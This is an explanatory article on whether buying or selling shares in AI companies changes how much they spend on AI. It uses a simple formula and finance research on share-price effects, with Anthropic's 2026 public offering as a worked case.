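# Whether buying AI company shares accelerates AI development

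## What buying a share does, and how its effect on AI can be estimated

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need a lot of money for chips, data centres and researchers, and part of it comes from investors who buy their shares. Many people who expect AI to advance quickly want to own these shares because they expect the companies to prosper. Some of them also fear that AI will do great harm, in the worst case by killing everyone, and do not want to speed it up. They ask whether buying a share in an AI company speeds up its work, and whether selling one slows it down. Economists have studied a similar question about companies that pollute.

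Investors who worry about AI disagree about whether buying shares accelerates its development. Some point out that a company on the stock exchange receives nothing when investors trade its shares, because the buyer pays another investor. They would not invest in a young private AI company, since that could give the company more to spend, but they see no harm in buying Microsoft shares on the exchange. A charity that opposes an AI company might want to hold its shares as a hedge, so that the charity has more money if the company succeeds.

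Others reply that each purchase raises the share price a little, at least on average. A higher price lets the company raise the same sum by selling a smaller part of itself, and lenders may charge it less interest. The first camp answers that prices are set by large funds, which together manage trillions of dollars. Each fund estimates what a share is worth, then buys below that price and sells above it. If a small investor pushes the price up, the funds sell until it returns to where it was. The second camp can cite GameStop and perhaps Tesla, where small investors seem to have moved the price, though GameStop was a small company and neither case may resemble the largest AI companies.

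In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that investing in AI companies gives them "more funding and more ambition" by default, but that Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have so much cash that their share prices hardly affect their funding. The person who began the online discussion *Ethical AI investments?* had sold holdings in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta without expecting to change the course of AI, because they did not want to "invest in the end of humanity". No estimate of the effect can refute that reason for divestment (selling, or refusing to hold, a company's securities because of what the company does). The effect is harder to guess than either side's opening argument suggests. One investor who leaned towards thinking AI shares were harmless was surprised by how large an effect Paul Christiano's *Analyzing divestment* (2019) had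 found.

### Shares and the two markets

A share is part of the ownership of a company. It usually gives its holder a vote at shareholder meetings and a part of any profits the company pays out. *Stocks*, a guide on the US government's website for investors, lists reasons companies issue shares, including paying for new products or larger facilities and repaying debts.

A company sells new shares in the primary market, and the buyers' money goes to the company. It may sell them to a limited group of investors in a private funding round, or to the general public in a public offering. Shareholders can later sell their shares to other investors in the secondary market, which includes stock exchanges such as the Nasdaq. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing Businesses and Public Projects with Stocks and Bonds* (2016) explains that the money spent on an exchange goes to the seller, not the company.

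The company still has reasons to care about its share price. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a higher price benefits employees who own shares, lets the company charge more for any new shares, and helps when it seeks a bank loan. An investor buying on the exchange can affect these only by moving the price, and the company's plans change only if its managers act on the new price.

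The share price also determines the company's market value, which is the price multiplied by the number of shares. In *Market Cap Explained*, FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers, gives the example of a company with 5 million shares at $20 each, which has a market value of $100 million. If the next trade is at $20.10, the market value rises by $500,000, although the trade may have involved only a few thousand dollars and the company has no more cash than before.

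### From the share price to a project

The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require for financing a company, averaged over its shares and its debt. Suppose a company gets four fifths of its financing from shares, on which shareholders require 9% a year, and one fifth from debt, which costs it 4% a year after tax. Its cost of capital is then 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 4% = 8%. Managers can't look up the return that shareholders require, so they have to estimate it. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) calls the resulting average the firm's "perceived cost of capital".

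A higher share price means a lower return for whoever buys at that price. If a share will bring its owner $10 a year, a buyer who pays $100 earns 10% and a buyer who pays $101 earns about 9.9%, a difference of about ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that can sell new shares at $101 instead of $100 therefore raises money slightly more cheaply.

Managers decide on projects with a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which they will approve one. If a data centre costs $100 million today and will bring in $108.5 million a year from now, its return is 8.5%. The managers would build it with a hurdle rate of 8% but not with one of 9%. A rise of 100 basis points would therefore stop this project, but a rise of one basis point, from 8% to 8.01%, would not. The smaller rise could stop only a project that the managers expected to earn between 8% and 8.01%.

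In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, finance professor Jonathan Berk explains how selling shares could affect a company's decisions. The seller has to lower the price to attract a buyer. Most managers expect to raise money from investors again one day, and a low share price makes that money more expensive, so fewer projects are worth doing. A purchase works in the opposite direction. Berk accepts this logic but doubts that the effect is large enough, because managers won't do anything differently unless the sale changes the cost of capital materially. Jules van Binsbergen, who wrote the underlying research with Berk, told Knowledge at Wharton that "if you sell stocks in a dirty company, somebody else will buy them."

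Even if share purchases lower a company's cost of capital, the company may not invest more. Companies often approve a project only if its expected return exceeds a minimum called the hurdle rate. The standard textbook advice is to base this rate on the cost of capital, but some managers leave it unchanged for years because they want a clear and stable rule. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, recorded the rates that large companies mention in calls with analysts and found hurdle rates about 3 percentage points above the cost of capital on average. If a company has a cost of capital of 8% and a fixed hurdle rate of 11%, a fall in the cost of capital to 7.99% may not change any of its investment decisions.

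### The difference one investor makes

An investor's effect on an AI company's spending depends on what would have happened without their money, so it can't be calculated from the fraction of the company they own. According to AUT's *What happens when AI giants go public?*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. Someone who owns a ten-thousandth of OpenAI has not necessarily added a ten-thousandth of that spending, or $5 million. If another investor would have bought the same shares on the same terms, OpenAI would have spent the same amount, and this owner added nothing. If a funding round would have collapsed without this owner's money, the owner may have added much more than $5 million.

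An investor's effect on a company is the difference between what the company does with the investor and what it would have done without. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines investor impact as the change that an investor's activity causes in a company's impact on the world. In its example, a company sells 10,000 solar panels a year, and each panel avoids three tons of carbon emissions over its life, so the company's impact is 30,000 tons. If an investor puts in $10 million and production grows by 10% as a result, the investor's impact is 3,000 tons.

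The calculation is easy because the example assumes the 10% growth, whereas someone considering buying AI shares would have to estimate it. Kölbel and colleagues also allow for a second kind of impact, in which the investor persuades the company to change how it operates, for instance by recycling old panels. A shareholder in an AI company might likewise press for more safety research. That could matter a good deal, but it is separate from the effect on how much the company spends and needs its own estimate.

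### A formula for the estimate

Five quantities are enough to organise an estimate of the amount:

Extra company spending per dollar invested = p(1 − d)s + m·b

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The share of the purchase price that reaches the company |
| d | Displacement: the share of the investor's money that others would have supplied had the investor stayed out |
| s | The fraction of the additional cash that the company spends |
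| m | Price multiplier: the dollars by which market value rises when someone buys one dollar of shares |
| b | Spending response: the extra dollars the company spends for each extra dollar of market value |

The formula is an accounting tool made for this question, not a result from the finance literature. It produces a forecast only once someone supplies the numbers. Two people who disagree about the answer can use it to find out which number they disagree about.

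The first term estimates how much more the company spends for each dollar invested. Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into a funding round and all of it reaches the company, so p is 1. If others would otherwise have supplied $900 of it, d is 0.9 and the company has $100 of additional capital, meaning money it wouldn't have without this investor. If it spends $60 of that and keeps the rest in reserve, s is 0.6. The first term is then 1 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.06, or six cents of additional spending per dollar invested.

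The second term covers the effect through the share price. For an ordinary purchase on an exchange, p is zero, so only m·b remains. To illustrate with invented numbers, if $1,000 of purchases raises the company's market value by $2,000, m is 2. (It can exceed 1 because the price of the few shares traded is used to value all the others.) If the company spends one extra cent per extra dollar of market value, b is 0.01, and m·b is two cents of extra spending per dollar invested.

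Selling shares has the opposite effect. In the last example, someone who sells $1,000 of shares on the exchange reduces the company's spending by $20. A funding round can involve both terms, since an eager investor may provide cash and also push up the valuation. The estimate must then count any extra proceeds from the higher price only once.

One commenter on *Ethical AI investments?* tried to estimate how much selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would reduce the company's AI spending. The commenter supposed that the sale would lower the share price by one cent for one month, and that Microsoft would pay 4% interest instead of 2% if its shares fell from $300 to $100. In proportion, a one-cent fall would raise the interest rate by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. On Microsoft's debt of about $60 billion, that is $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month. Assuming that a tenth of Microsoft's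 spending went to AI, the commenter calculated that the sale would reduce AI spending by $500, or about a sixth of a cent per dollar of shares sold.

This guess implies a very large m and a very small b. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so a one-cent rise in the share price would add about $74 million to its market value and make m about 250, though only for a month. The commenter suspected that one cent was too much. The implied b is less than a thousandth of a cent of AI spending per dollar of market value. It covers only the interest on debt. The commenter left out the gain from issuing shares at a higher price because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, and a company in that position saves money when its price falls. The modest final figure therefore depends on two extreme values, and correcting only one of them would change it greatly.

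The same commenter argued that $1,000 of share purchases can't make Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, because Microsoft would then profit by buying its own shares and would keep buying until the advantage was gone. The argument is useful for checking very high estimates, but it assumes that managers notice and take the opportunity. It also limits only how much richer the company becomes, and spending might rise by more than that if managers respond to a high share price by borrowing.

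One participant also argued that if the price did not visibly change between the first share sold and the last, the effect on the company can hardly matter. Another objected that a low probability of an effect does not make the expected effect negligible. The objection is sound, because a small order may leave the price unchanged nearly every time but occasionally move it by a whole cent, just as a tiny change in the hurdle rate leaves nearly every project unaffected but occasionally stops one. So m and b have to be averages over all possible outcomes, though those averages can still be very small.

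The formula estimates company spending, so an investor worried about AI also needs to know what fraction of that spending goes to AI. The commenter's one tenth was a guess at the average across Microsoft's spending. A reply pointed out that Microsoft could plausibly put most of any additional dollar into AI even while most of its budget goes to other things. On that assumption, the $500 would become several thousand dollars if the other guesses stayed the same.

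## Finding out whether the company receives the money

Of the five quantities in the formula, p is the easiest to find, because it depends on who sells the shares. It is zero when another investor sells them and slightly below 1 when the company does, because the banks that arrange the sale take a fee.

Investors who buy through a fund or another vehicle also need to know how it uses their money. Suppose it keeps 5% as a fee, then spends 60% of the rest on new shares and the remainder on shares from existing holders. Then p is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

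The table gives p for the common ways of getting AI shares. It leaves out displacement and any effect on the share price.

| Way of getting the shares | Who receives the money | p |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase on an exchange | Another investor | 0, unless the company is selling into the market |
| Index fund | Investors who sell to the fund | 0, with the same exception |
| Allocation in a public offering | The company, and any existing holders who sell alongside it | The company's fraction of the shares sold, less fees |
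| Purchase on the first day of trading | Another investor, often one who had an allocation | 0 |
| Employee share sale or tender offer | Employees | 0 |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Whoever sold the shares to the vehicle, after its manager's fees | Near 1 for new shares, 0 for existing ones |
| Private round | The company, and any existing holders who sell | Usually near 1 |
| New shares sold gradually into the market | The company or another investor; the buyer can't tell which | On average, the company's fraction of the shares traded |
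| Convertible note | The company, if the buyer lends to it directly | Near 1, or 0 for a note bought from another lender |

In a private round, nearly all the money goes to the company. When it announced a round in 2025, Anthropic said the investment would expand its capacity, deepen its safety research and support its growth abroad. The announced size of a round can overstate the new money the company receives, because existing holders may be selling some of the shares, or investors may have promised some of the money earlier. According to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, a later Anthropic round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed.

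A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists only to hold particular shares, often in a private company such as a frontier lab. Its investors can ask whether it is buying new shares from the lab, which would receive the money, or existing shares from an employee or early investor. They can also ask whether the lab approved the purchase. Before Anthropic's public offering, Forge Global, a marketplace for private companies' shares, warned that Anthropic would treat any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, as void unless Anthropic had approved it. A buyer could therefore pay for a stake that Anthropic does not recognise.

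British savers could also buy shares in investment trusts, which are listed companies that hold investments. MoneyWeek reported that five of them held Anthropic shares before the offering. Someone who bought a trust's shares on the exchange paid another shareholder. The trust received no new money to invest, so p was zero.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. The company receives cash when it borrows, but no more when the note becomes shares. Its accounts can obscure this, because a change in the note's value can appear as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a reported $80 billion loss to notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its shares rose. Anthropic had not spent that money, and its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion.

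### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company that does this in the United States publishes a prospectus describing its business and the terms of the sale, and the cover gives the numbers needed to calculate p. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the draft prospectus of 17 November, lists 801,351,354 shares for sale by the company and 23,648,646 by existing holders. Anthropic would receive nothing for the holders' shares, so it would receive 801,351,354 ÷ 825,000,000, or about 97%, of the money before fees.

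This fraction varies between companies. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* contrasts Anthropic's plan to let existing shareholders sell with the IPO of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June.

In its pricing announcement of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks running it had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from the company.

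| Date | Shares sold by Anthropic | Shares sold by existing holders | Anthropic's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November (draft) | 801,351,354 | 23,648,646 | 97.1% |
| 18 November (pricing) | 956,351,354 | 23,648,646 | 97.6% |
| 20 November (closing) | 1,103,351,354 | 23,648,646 | 97.9% |

Buyers in the offering paid about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and about $2 billion to existing holders. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time, which brought its total to $117.6 billion before fees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Fees therefore barely change p, which was about 0.97 or 0.98 for a buyer in the offering.

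The existing holders sold the same number of shares throughout, so all 302 million added shares came from Anthropic. If strong demand made the offering larger, Anthropic received all the money from the increase. A single order may only have replaced someone else's, but d accounts for this in the formula.

Buying shares on the exchange can help the company sell more shares through the banks' option, if the purchases hold the price up. Banks often sell more shares than the basic offering contains and then have to obtain the additional ones. If the market price is above the offer price, they buy them from the company. If it is below, they can buy them more cheaply on the exchange, and the company receives nothing for them. The shares covered by Anthropic's option were worth $12.2 billion at the offer price. The option could have stayed open for 30 days, but the banks had used all of it by the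 second day of trading, so later buyers couldn't affect how many of these shares the company sold.

Anthropic received money from investors who bought shares in its offering, but not from those who bought identical shares from other investors once trading opened. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the offering reserved up to 20% of its shares for ordinary investors. Someone who bought 100 shares in the offering paid $8,300, and about $8,130 of that went to Anthropic before fees. Someone who waited until trading opened the next day paid $11,150 for 100 shares, based on the opening price of $111.50 given in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). All of that money went to other investors. If the seller had bought the shares in the offering, the seller made a profit of $2,850.

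A buyer can't work out p from the price. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), the shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November. Someone who bought on the exchange that week could have paid about as much as a buyer in the offering, but Anthropic would have received nothing from the trade.

Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought shares in the private sale. All of the shares were new, so p was about 1. Google bought about $10 billion worth. Zinner notes that this purchase also reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google, under certain conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Some of Google's money may therefore have arrived earlier than it would have otherwise, without adding to the total. That would raise d and leave p unchanged. A high p also doesn't mean that the company will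 spend the cash soon. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's reserves at $131 billion even before the offering.

### When a company or its staff trade the shares

In a tender offer, a buyer offers to purchase shares from many holders at a set price. Private companies use these offers to let employees sell some of their shares. Anthropic's staff reportedly sold about $5 billion of shares this way in early 2026, with a limit of $10 million per person. If outside investors buy the shares, p is zero, and if the company buys them, its cash falls. A lab could also raise $1 billion in a private round and spend $200 million of it on its employees' shares. That would leave $800 million for the lab's work, so p should be 0.8 even though the investors paid the lab the full $1 billion.

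A tender offer can still help the company keep its staff, since employees who can sell some shares have less reason to leave for a job that pays more in cash. One could estimate this benefit as the extra pay the company would otherwise have needed to keep them. If a $5 billion sale saved the company a hypothetical $250 million in pay, the benefit would be five cents per dollar, equivalent to p = 0.05. But the sale could instead cause the company to lose staff, because some employees with $10 million might retire.

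Listed companies that pay staff partly in shares keep issuing new shares without a public offering. When an employee sells such a share on the exchange, the buyer in a sense pays part of the employee's wages. But the company has already issued the share, and the employee would probably have found another buyer, so p is still zero. The buyer can help the company only by raising the share price, which lets the company provide the same pay with fewer shares.

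Many companies also buy back their own shares, so an investor who sells on the exchange may be selling to the company itself and taking cash out of it. Usually the company would have bought from someone else that day, so the sale doesn't change how much cash it has. If the company has decided to spend $10 billion on buybacks, a higher share price means it gets fewer shares for the same money. If it has decided to buy a fixed number of shares, an outside investor who pushes the price up leaves it with less to spend on AI.

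A company can also sell new shares gradually through a broker in ordinary trading, which is called an at-the-market offering. If the company sells 2% of the shares that change hands on some day, p for that day's buyers averages 0.02. One buyer's effect on how many shares the company sells depends on the broker's instructions. A broker with a fixed number of shares to sell will sell them with or without this buyer. A broker who sells 2% of each day's volume, or sells only above a certain price, will sell more when demand rises. US companies disclose these programmes in their filings, so an investor can at least check whether one is open.

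### Index funds that have to buy

An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the Nasdaq-100, and has to buy a company's shares when that company joins the list. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December 2026. According to MarketWatch, new companies used to wait months to join such indexes, but now need only 15 trading days to qualify for the Nasdaq-100.

Estimates of the resulting purchases differ by a factor of two. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index. Michael Parekh's *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (2026) cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion. On these figures, someone with $1,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund will hold roughly $7.50 to $15 of Anthropic shares.

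The funds will buy from other investors, so p is zero. But they may still have helped Anthropic raise money in November. SpaceX had already joined the index under the fast-track rule, and investors in Anthropic's offering could expect the funds to need its shares within weeks. Anyone who planned to sell to the funds had a reason to pay more for new shares, and nearly all of that money went to Anthropic. It is hard to know how much this added to the price, or how much to attribute to one person's savings in a fund.

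### Governments that buy only existing shares

Under Open Global Investment, a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people and governments around the world could own part of the companies that develop advanced AI. A reply to the proposal suggested that governments could do this without speeding up AI by buying shares of listed companies only in "highly efficient secondary markets" and staying out of public offerings. Their purchases would then not change the share price or the company's cash. Shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia would give them indirect stakes in several frontier labs.

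The suggestion is right about the cash, because a government that follows this rule has a p of zero as long as it also avoids companies with an open at-the-market offering.

The claim about the price is much less certain. It means that m is zero, and a government could easily buy enough shares for even a small m to matter. With the invented values used earlier, an m of 2 and a b of 0.01, purchases of $100 billion would raise company spending by $2 billion, even if none of the government's money went to the companies. Some of the increase could reach the labs, since Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought new shares from Anthropic in November.

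Governments would also have to announce such a policy, or at least could not hide it for long. People who fund a private lab usually hope to sell their shares later at a higher price. If they know governments will buy shares once the lab is listed, they may invest more now. The governments would then encourage investment in the primary market without taking part in it.

If the investors who sell to the governments put 1% of the $100 billion they receive into new shares of AI companies, those companies get another $1 billion. But the governments have to tax or borrow to get the money, which leaves less for other investors, some of whom might have funded AI companies. The net effect could be positive or negative. Buying only existing shares keeps a government's own money out of the companies, but the policy leaves the pace of AI unchanged only if these indirect effects are small and the purchases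 hardly affect the share price.

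## Estimating how far a purchase moves the share price

For a purchase of existing shares, the estimate depends on the price multiplier m, the rise in market value per dollar of purchases. Economists' estimates of m differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Much of the disagreement is about how long a price change lasts, which matters a lot to people who buy shares and keep them.

Nobody can buy a share unless someone else gives it up, and a higher price persuades some holders to do so. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which investors cut the number of shares they want when the price rises by 1%. The formula for m follows in three lines:

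1. A purchase of D dollars in a company worth V dollars takes up a fraction D/V of its shares.
2. For other investors to give up that fraction, the price has to rise by the fraction (D/V) ÷ elasticity.
3. The market value therefore rises by V × (D/V) ÷ elasticity = D ÷ elasticity, so m = 1 ÷ elasticity.

The elasticity in the formula is an average over all the company's shares, including those held by founders and index funds that ignore the price. If these holders own half the shares and the other shareholders have an elasticity of 2, the average is 1, so m is also 1.

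### Why the effect doesn't shrink as the company grows

The company's value V cancels out in the last line. If the elasticity is 2, buying $10,000 of shares raises a company's market value by $5,000, whether the company is worth $4 billion or $4 trillion. The percentage rise in the share price is a thousand times smaller for the larger company, but it applies to a thousand times as much value.

As an economy grows, one person's effect on the price of a good shrinks towards zero, but their effect on the quantity produced does not. People who consider their purchase too small to matter tend to overlook this. The economist Philip Trammell explains the mistake for ordinary goods in *Ethical Consumerism* (2024). Suppose that in an economy of one billion people, buying one more unit of meat raises production by half a unit, because the higher price leads other people to buy half a unit less. In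 an economy of two billion people with the same mix of tastes and producers, the purchase moves the price half as much, but twice as many people respond, so production still rises by about half a unit.

A company doesn't automatically issue more shares when their price rises, the way a farmer might raise more pigs when pig prices rise. For shares, the argument therefore shows only that a purchase still affects market value, not how large the effect is. If the elasticity is 5,000, a $10,000 purchase adds $2 to the value of any company, large or small. To show that the effect is negligible, an investor needs evidence that others will sell at almost the same price, and the company's size isn't evidence of that.

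Trammell also warns that people who change what they buy affect the markets for similar goods. Someone who sells Microsoft shares to a new buyer may spend the money on Nvidia shares, which would raise Nvidia's value too. But if the buyer sold Google shares to pay for the Microsoft shares, the purchase may have little effect on the combined value of AI companies.

### Textbook models and measurements

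Standard models of the stock market imply elasticities above 5,000 for individual shares, which means m is about 0.0002. In these models, a mix of other shares can replace any one company's shares almost perfectly. If Microsoft's price rises for no good reason, investors sell Microsoft and buy the mix until the price is nearly back where it was. These models formalize the argument that large funds cancel out the effect of small investors' trades.

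Economists who try to measure elasticities usually get far lower values. Davis, Kargar and Li (2024), in *Why is Asset Demand Inelastic?*, put the typical measured value at about 2, which makes the multiplier m about 0.5. The multipliers in the studies they cite range from 0.3 to 15.

Elasticity is hard to measure because investors' opinions affect both prices and holdings. When a company becomes fashionable, investors buy more of its shares and the price rises, so a simple comparison could suggest that investors want more shares when the price is higher. In *A Demand System Approach to Asset Pricing* (2019), Koijen and Yogo avoid this problem by using the limits on which shares most institutions can hold. If many large funds can hold a company's shares, more money is available to buy them than to buy shares in a similar company that few large funds can hold.

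For each institution and company, they calculate how much money would go into the company's shares if every other institution divided its money equally among the shares on its list. They use this amount to predict the share price, and assume that it is unrelated to the institution's own opinion of the company. They then compare companies with similar profits, growth and other characteristics to see how much less of a company's stock the institution holds when the predicted price is higher.

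*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) extends this method to let investors respond to one another. If some investors stop looking for bargains, others have more reason to look. The researchers found that this response makes up for about two thirds of the lost elasticity, while the usual view of financial markets is that it makes up for all of the loss.

Their data come from the quarterly reports of large US institutions from 2001 to 2020, which cover about 80% of the market's value. The average elasticity was about 0.44, so m was about 2.3. In a 2022 presentation of the work, Haddad and colleagues estimated that the increase in a company's value from a dollar of purchases had grown from $2.50 to $3, because index funds had replaced some of the investors who respond to prices.

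Haddad and colleagues also found lower elasticities for larger companies. Institutions trade their largest holdings relatively little, perhaps because a big change in one of these holdings could greatly affect their returns. Lower elasticities suggest an m above 2.3 for the largest AI companies. But Haddad and colleagues assumed that elasticity falls linearly with the logarithm of company size, and by their estimates it reaches zero at about 280 times the size of a typical company. The formula for m stops working at that point, and companies worth trillions of dollars are beyond it, so the method can't give a reliable value for them.

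### What happens when a company joins an index

When a company joins the S&P 500, funds that track the index must buy its shares regardless of its prospects, which makes these purchases closer to an experiment. If the price then jumps, the purchases are a more likely cause than news about the company.

Two studies published in 1986 found jumps of about 3%. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) tracks the effect over four decades, measuring the change in price relative to the index from the day before the announcement to the day after the company joins or leaves.

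| Period | Average change on joining | Average change on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.4% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | +1.0% | −0.6% |

The changes in the last row are too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same decades, index funds went from buying almost none of a new member's shares to buying more than 6% of them. If m had stayed the same, the price jumps should have grown.

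Part of the explanation is that many companies now join the S&P 500 from an index of medium-sized companies. Funds that follow the smaller index sell the shares just as the S&P 500 funds buy them. In 2010–2020 these moves made up 63% of additions, and index funds bought a net 0.3% of the company's shares on average. For the other 37%, they bought 5.6%. The overall average was therefore 0.63 × 0.3% + 0.37 × 5.6%, or about 2.3%.

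Prices in this sample rose by 0.8% on average, so m is about 0.35 (0.8 / 2.3). Greenwood and Sammon report 0.37 using unrounded numbers, down from 6.75 in the late 1990s.

If the stock market now absorbs purchases in general this well, m is below 0.4 for an ordinary investor too. Trading has become cheaper, but most of the fall in trading costs came before the index effect disappeared, and the fall was too small to explain the disappearance.

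Greenwood and Sammon mainly credit institutions that prepare to sell to the index funds. The asset manager BlackRock alone has more than 60 people researching indexes. In 2020, index funds bought an average of 7.5% of the shares of each company added to the index, but the total held by institutions rose by only 0.65% of the shares, so other institutions must have supplied most of what the funds bought. Nobody prepares like this for one person's purchase of Nvidia shares, so the m for that purchase could be higher than 0.37.

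Traders may also guess which companies will join the index and buy their shares before the announcement. Part of the price rise would then happen before the usual measurement starts. When Greenwood and Sammon start measuring 20 trading days earlier, m falls from 9.1 in the late 1990s to 1.3 in the 2010s. They doubt that guessing explains much of the decline, because the next company to join is still hard to predict.

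The rise in a company's share price when it joins an index may not have disappeared everywhere. Shares of companies that joined the Russell 1000, which is broader than the S&P 500, from outside the Russell indexes rose by an average of 17% around the change in the 2000s and 8.5% in the 2010s, a decline that could be due to chance. Tesla's shares rose by 53% between the announcement in 2020 that it would join the S&P 500 and the date it joined. But that period lasted 32 days instead of the usual week or so, and Tesla may have had other good news in the meantime.

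The index evidence seems to conflict with Haddad and colleagues' finding that index funds have made demand for individual shares about 11% less elastic over 20 years. Both can be right if institutions have become much better at handling announced index changes but not unexpected purchases. In that case, 0.37 is a low estimate of the price effect of an ordinary investor's purchase.

### The case against the usual estimates

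*How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, a February 2026 paper by Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp, argues that the usual methods behind the low elasticities can produce estimates that are wrong by orders of magnitude. Van Binsbergen, with Jonathan Berk, also wrote research that casts doubt on divestment.

The argument starts from a difference between shares and groceries. If an apple costs 1% more, the buyer pays more for the same apple. A share can be resold, so its value to the buyer depends partly on the resale price. Suppose a share costs $101 instead of $100, and its price will still be 1% higher than it otherwise would have been when the buyer sells. The buyer pays more but gets more back, so the return is almost the same. If the price were going to fall back to $100 by tomorrow, anyone holding the share would have a strong reason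 to sell today.

To measure investors' true elasticity, a researcher would need a surprise price change that disappears by the next time investors can trade and leaves other share prices unchanged. If investors keep a share after a lasting price rise, the researcher might wrongly conclude that they hardly care about prices.

When price changes last longer, the estimated elasticity is too low. If a price change lasts two years on average and investors can trade daily, the chance that it disappears by the next trade is about 1 in 730, and the estimated elasticity is about 1/730 of the true one. An estimate of 0.4 would then correspond to a true elasticity of 292 and an m of 0.003 for a purchase that moves the price for a single day. Researchers can't correct every estimate by multiplying it by 730, because the error depends on how the price moves afterwards. If investors expect the price to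 rise further, the estimated elasticity can be negative.

Van Binsbergen and his co-authors illustrate this with a central bank that unexpectedly promises to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year, then let it fall back over a week. Investors have no reason to sell on the day of the announcement, because the return over the coming year hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at that day would estimate an elasticity of zero. In the final week, investors sell heavily to avoid the fall, and the central bank has to buy heavily to keep its promise.

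Van Binsbergen and colleagues then test the predicted prices that Koijen and Yogo use. If the differences in these prices disappeared within a month, a share whose predicted price was 1% too high should return about 1% less over that month. Instead, such shares returned about as much as others or slightly more. Koijen and Yogo's method also requires elasticities to be positive. Without that requirement, about half of the estimates were negative, which would mean investors want more of a share because it is expensive. This is good evidence that the method doesn't measure how investors respond to a brief change in price.

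Davis and colleagues also start from the fact that price changes last, but use it to explain why investors trade so little against them. In their formula, elasticity is 1 plus the product of two numbers. One is the percentage by which investors cut a holding's weight in their portfolio when its expected return falls by one percentage point. The other is the fraction of a price change that reverses over the next period.

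In the textbook models, the first number is about 7,000 and the whole price change reverses, so the elasticity is about 7,000. Davis and colleagues estimate that only 3% of a price change reverses within a month, which lowers the elasticity to 1 + 7,000 × 0.03 = 211. They also find that other shares are much worse substitutes than the models assume. This reduces the first number to about 435 and the elasticity to about 14, which gives an m of 0.07.

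Van Binsbergen and colleagues object that this isn't strictly an elasticity, because it depends on how quickly the price change fades. The objection matters less for estimating the effect of a purchase, because that requires knowing how investors respond to the price change the purchase causes.

Aditya Chaudhry, who discussed the critique at a 2026 finance conference, summarised the existing research as finding that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 2%. Chaudhry's slides cite index studies as well as studies based on holdings, so the figure does not come from Koijen and Yogo's method alone. But the critique also applies to index studies if the price changes they measure were expected or lasted a long time.

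### Why it matters how long the buyer keeps the shares

Van Binsbergen and colleagues accept that lasting purchases can have a large multiplier even when true elasticities are very large. In their example, a buyer wants to permanently raise the value of the whole stock market by 1%. The other investors own 60% of the shares and keep 75% of their wealth in them. Shares pay 1.7% a year in dividends and earn 6 percentage points a year more than safe investments.

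Since the price won't fall back, the other investors lose only about 0.017 percentage points a year in dividend yield. They cut shares from 75% to about 74.8% of their wealth. The buyer therefore needs only 0.32% of all shares to keep prices 1% higher, and m is 3.14.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that a dollar moved into the stock market as a whole, for instance from bonds, adds as much as $5 to the combined value of all companies. This estimate does not apply to a switch from one company's shares to another's, because other shares can replace Microsoft's much more easily than bonds can replace the whole stock market. Someone who moves savings from a bank account into Microsoft shares may raise both the value of the whole market and Microsoft's price relative to other shares, but most of the increase in the market's value would go to companies other than Microsoft.

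Davis and colleagues' formula gives a rough answer for a single company. Suppose its shares pay monthly dividends worth 0.2% of their price. A permanent price rise of 1% then lowers the monthly return by about 0.002 percentage points. At the measured value of 435, investors respond by reducing the company's weight in their portfolios by about 0.9%. They also need 1% fewer shares to keep the same dollar amount invested, because each share is worth more. The elasticity is therefore about 1.9, and m is about 0.5. If the company pays no dividends, m is about 1.

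This estimate depends on how well other shares can replace the company's, but even the textbook value of 7,000 gives an elasticity of 15 and an m of 0.07 for a permanent price rise, more than 300 times the usual textbook m. The textbook elasticity applies to price changes that soon disappear, so it doesn't show that buying and holding shares has no effect.

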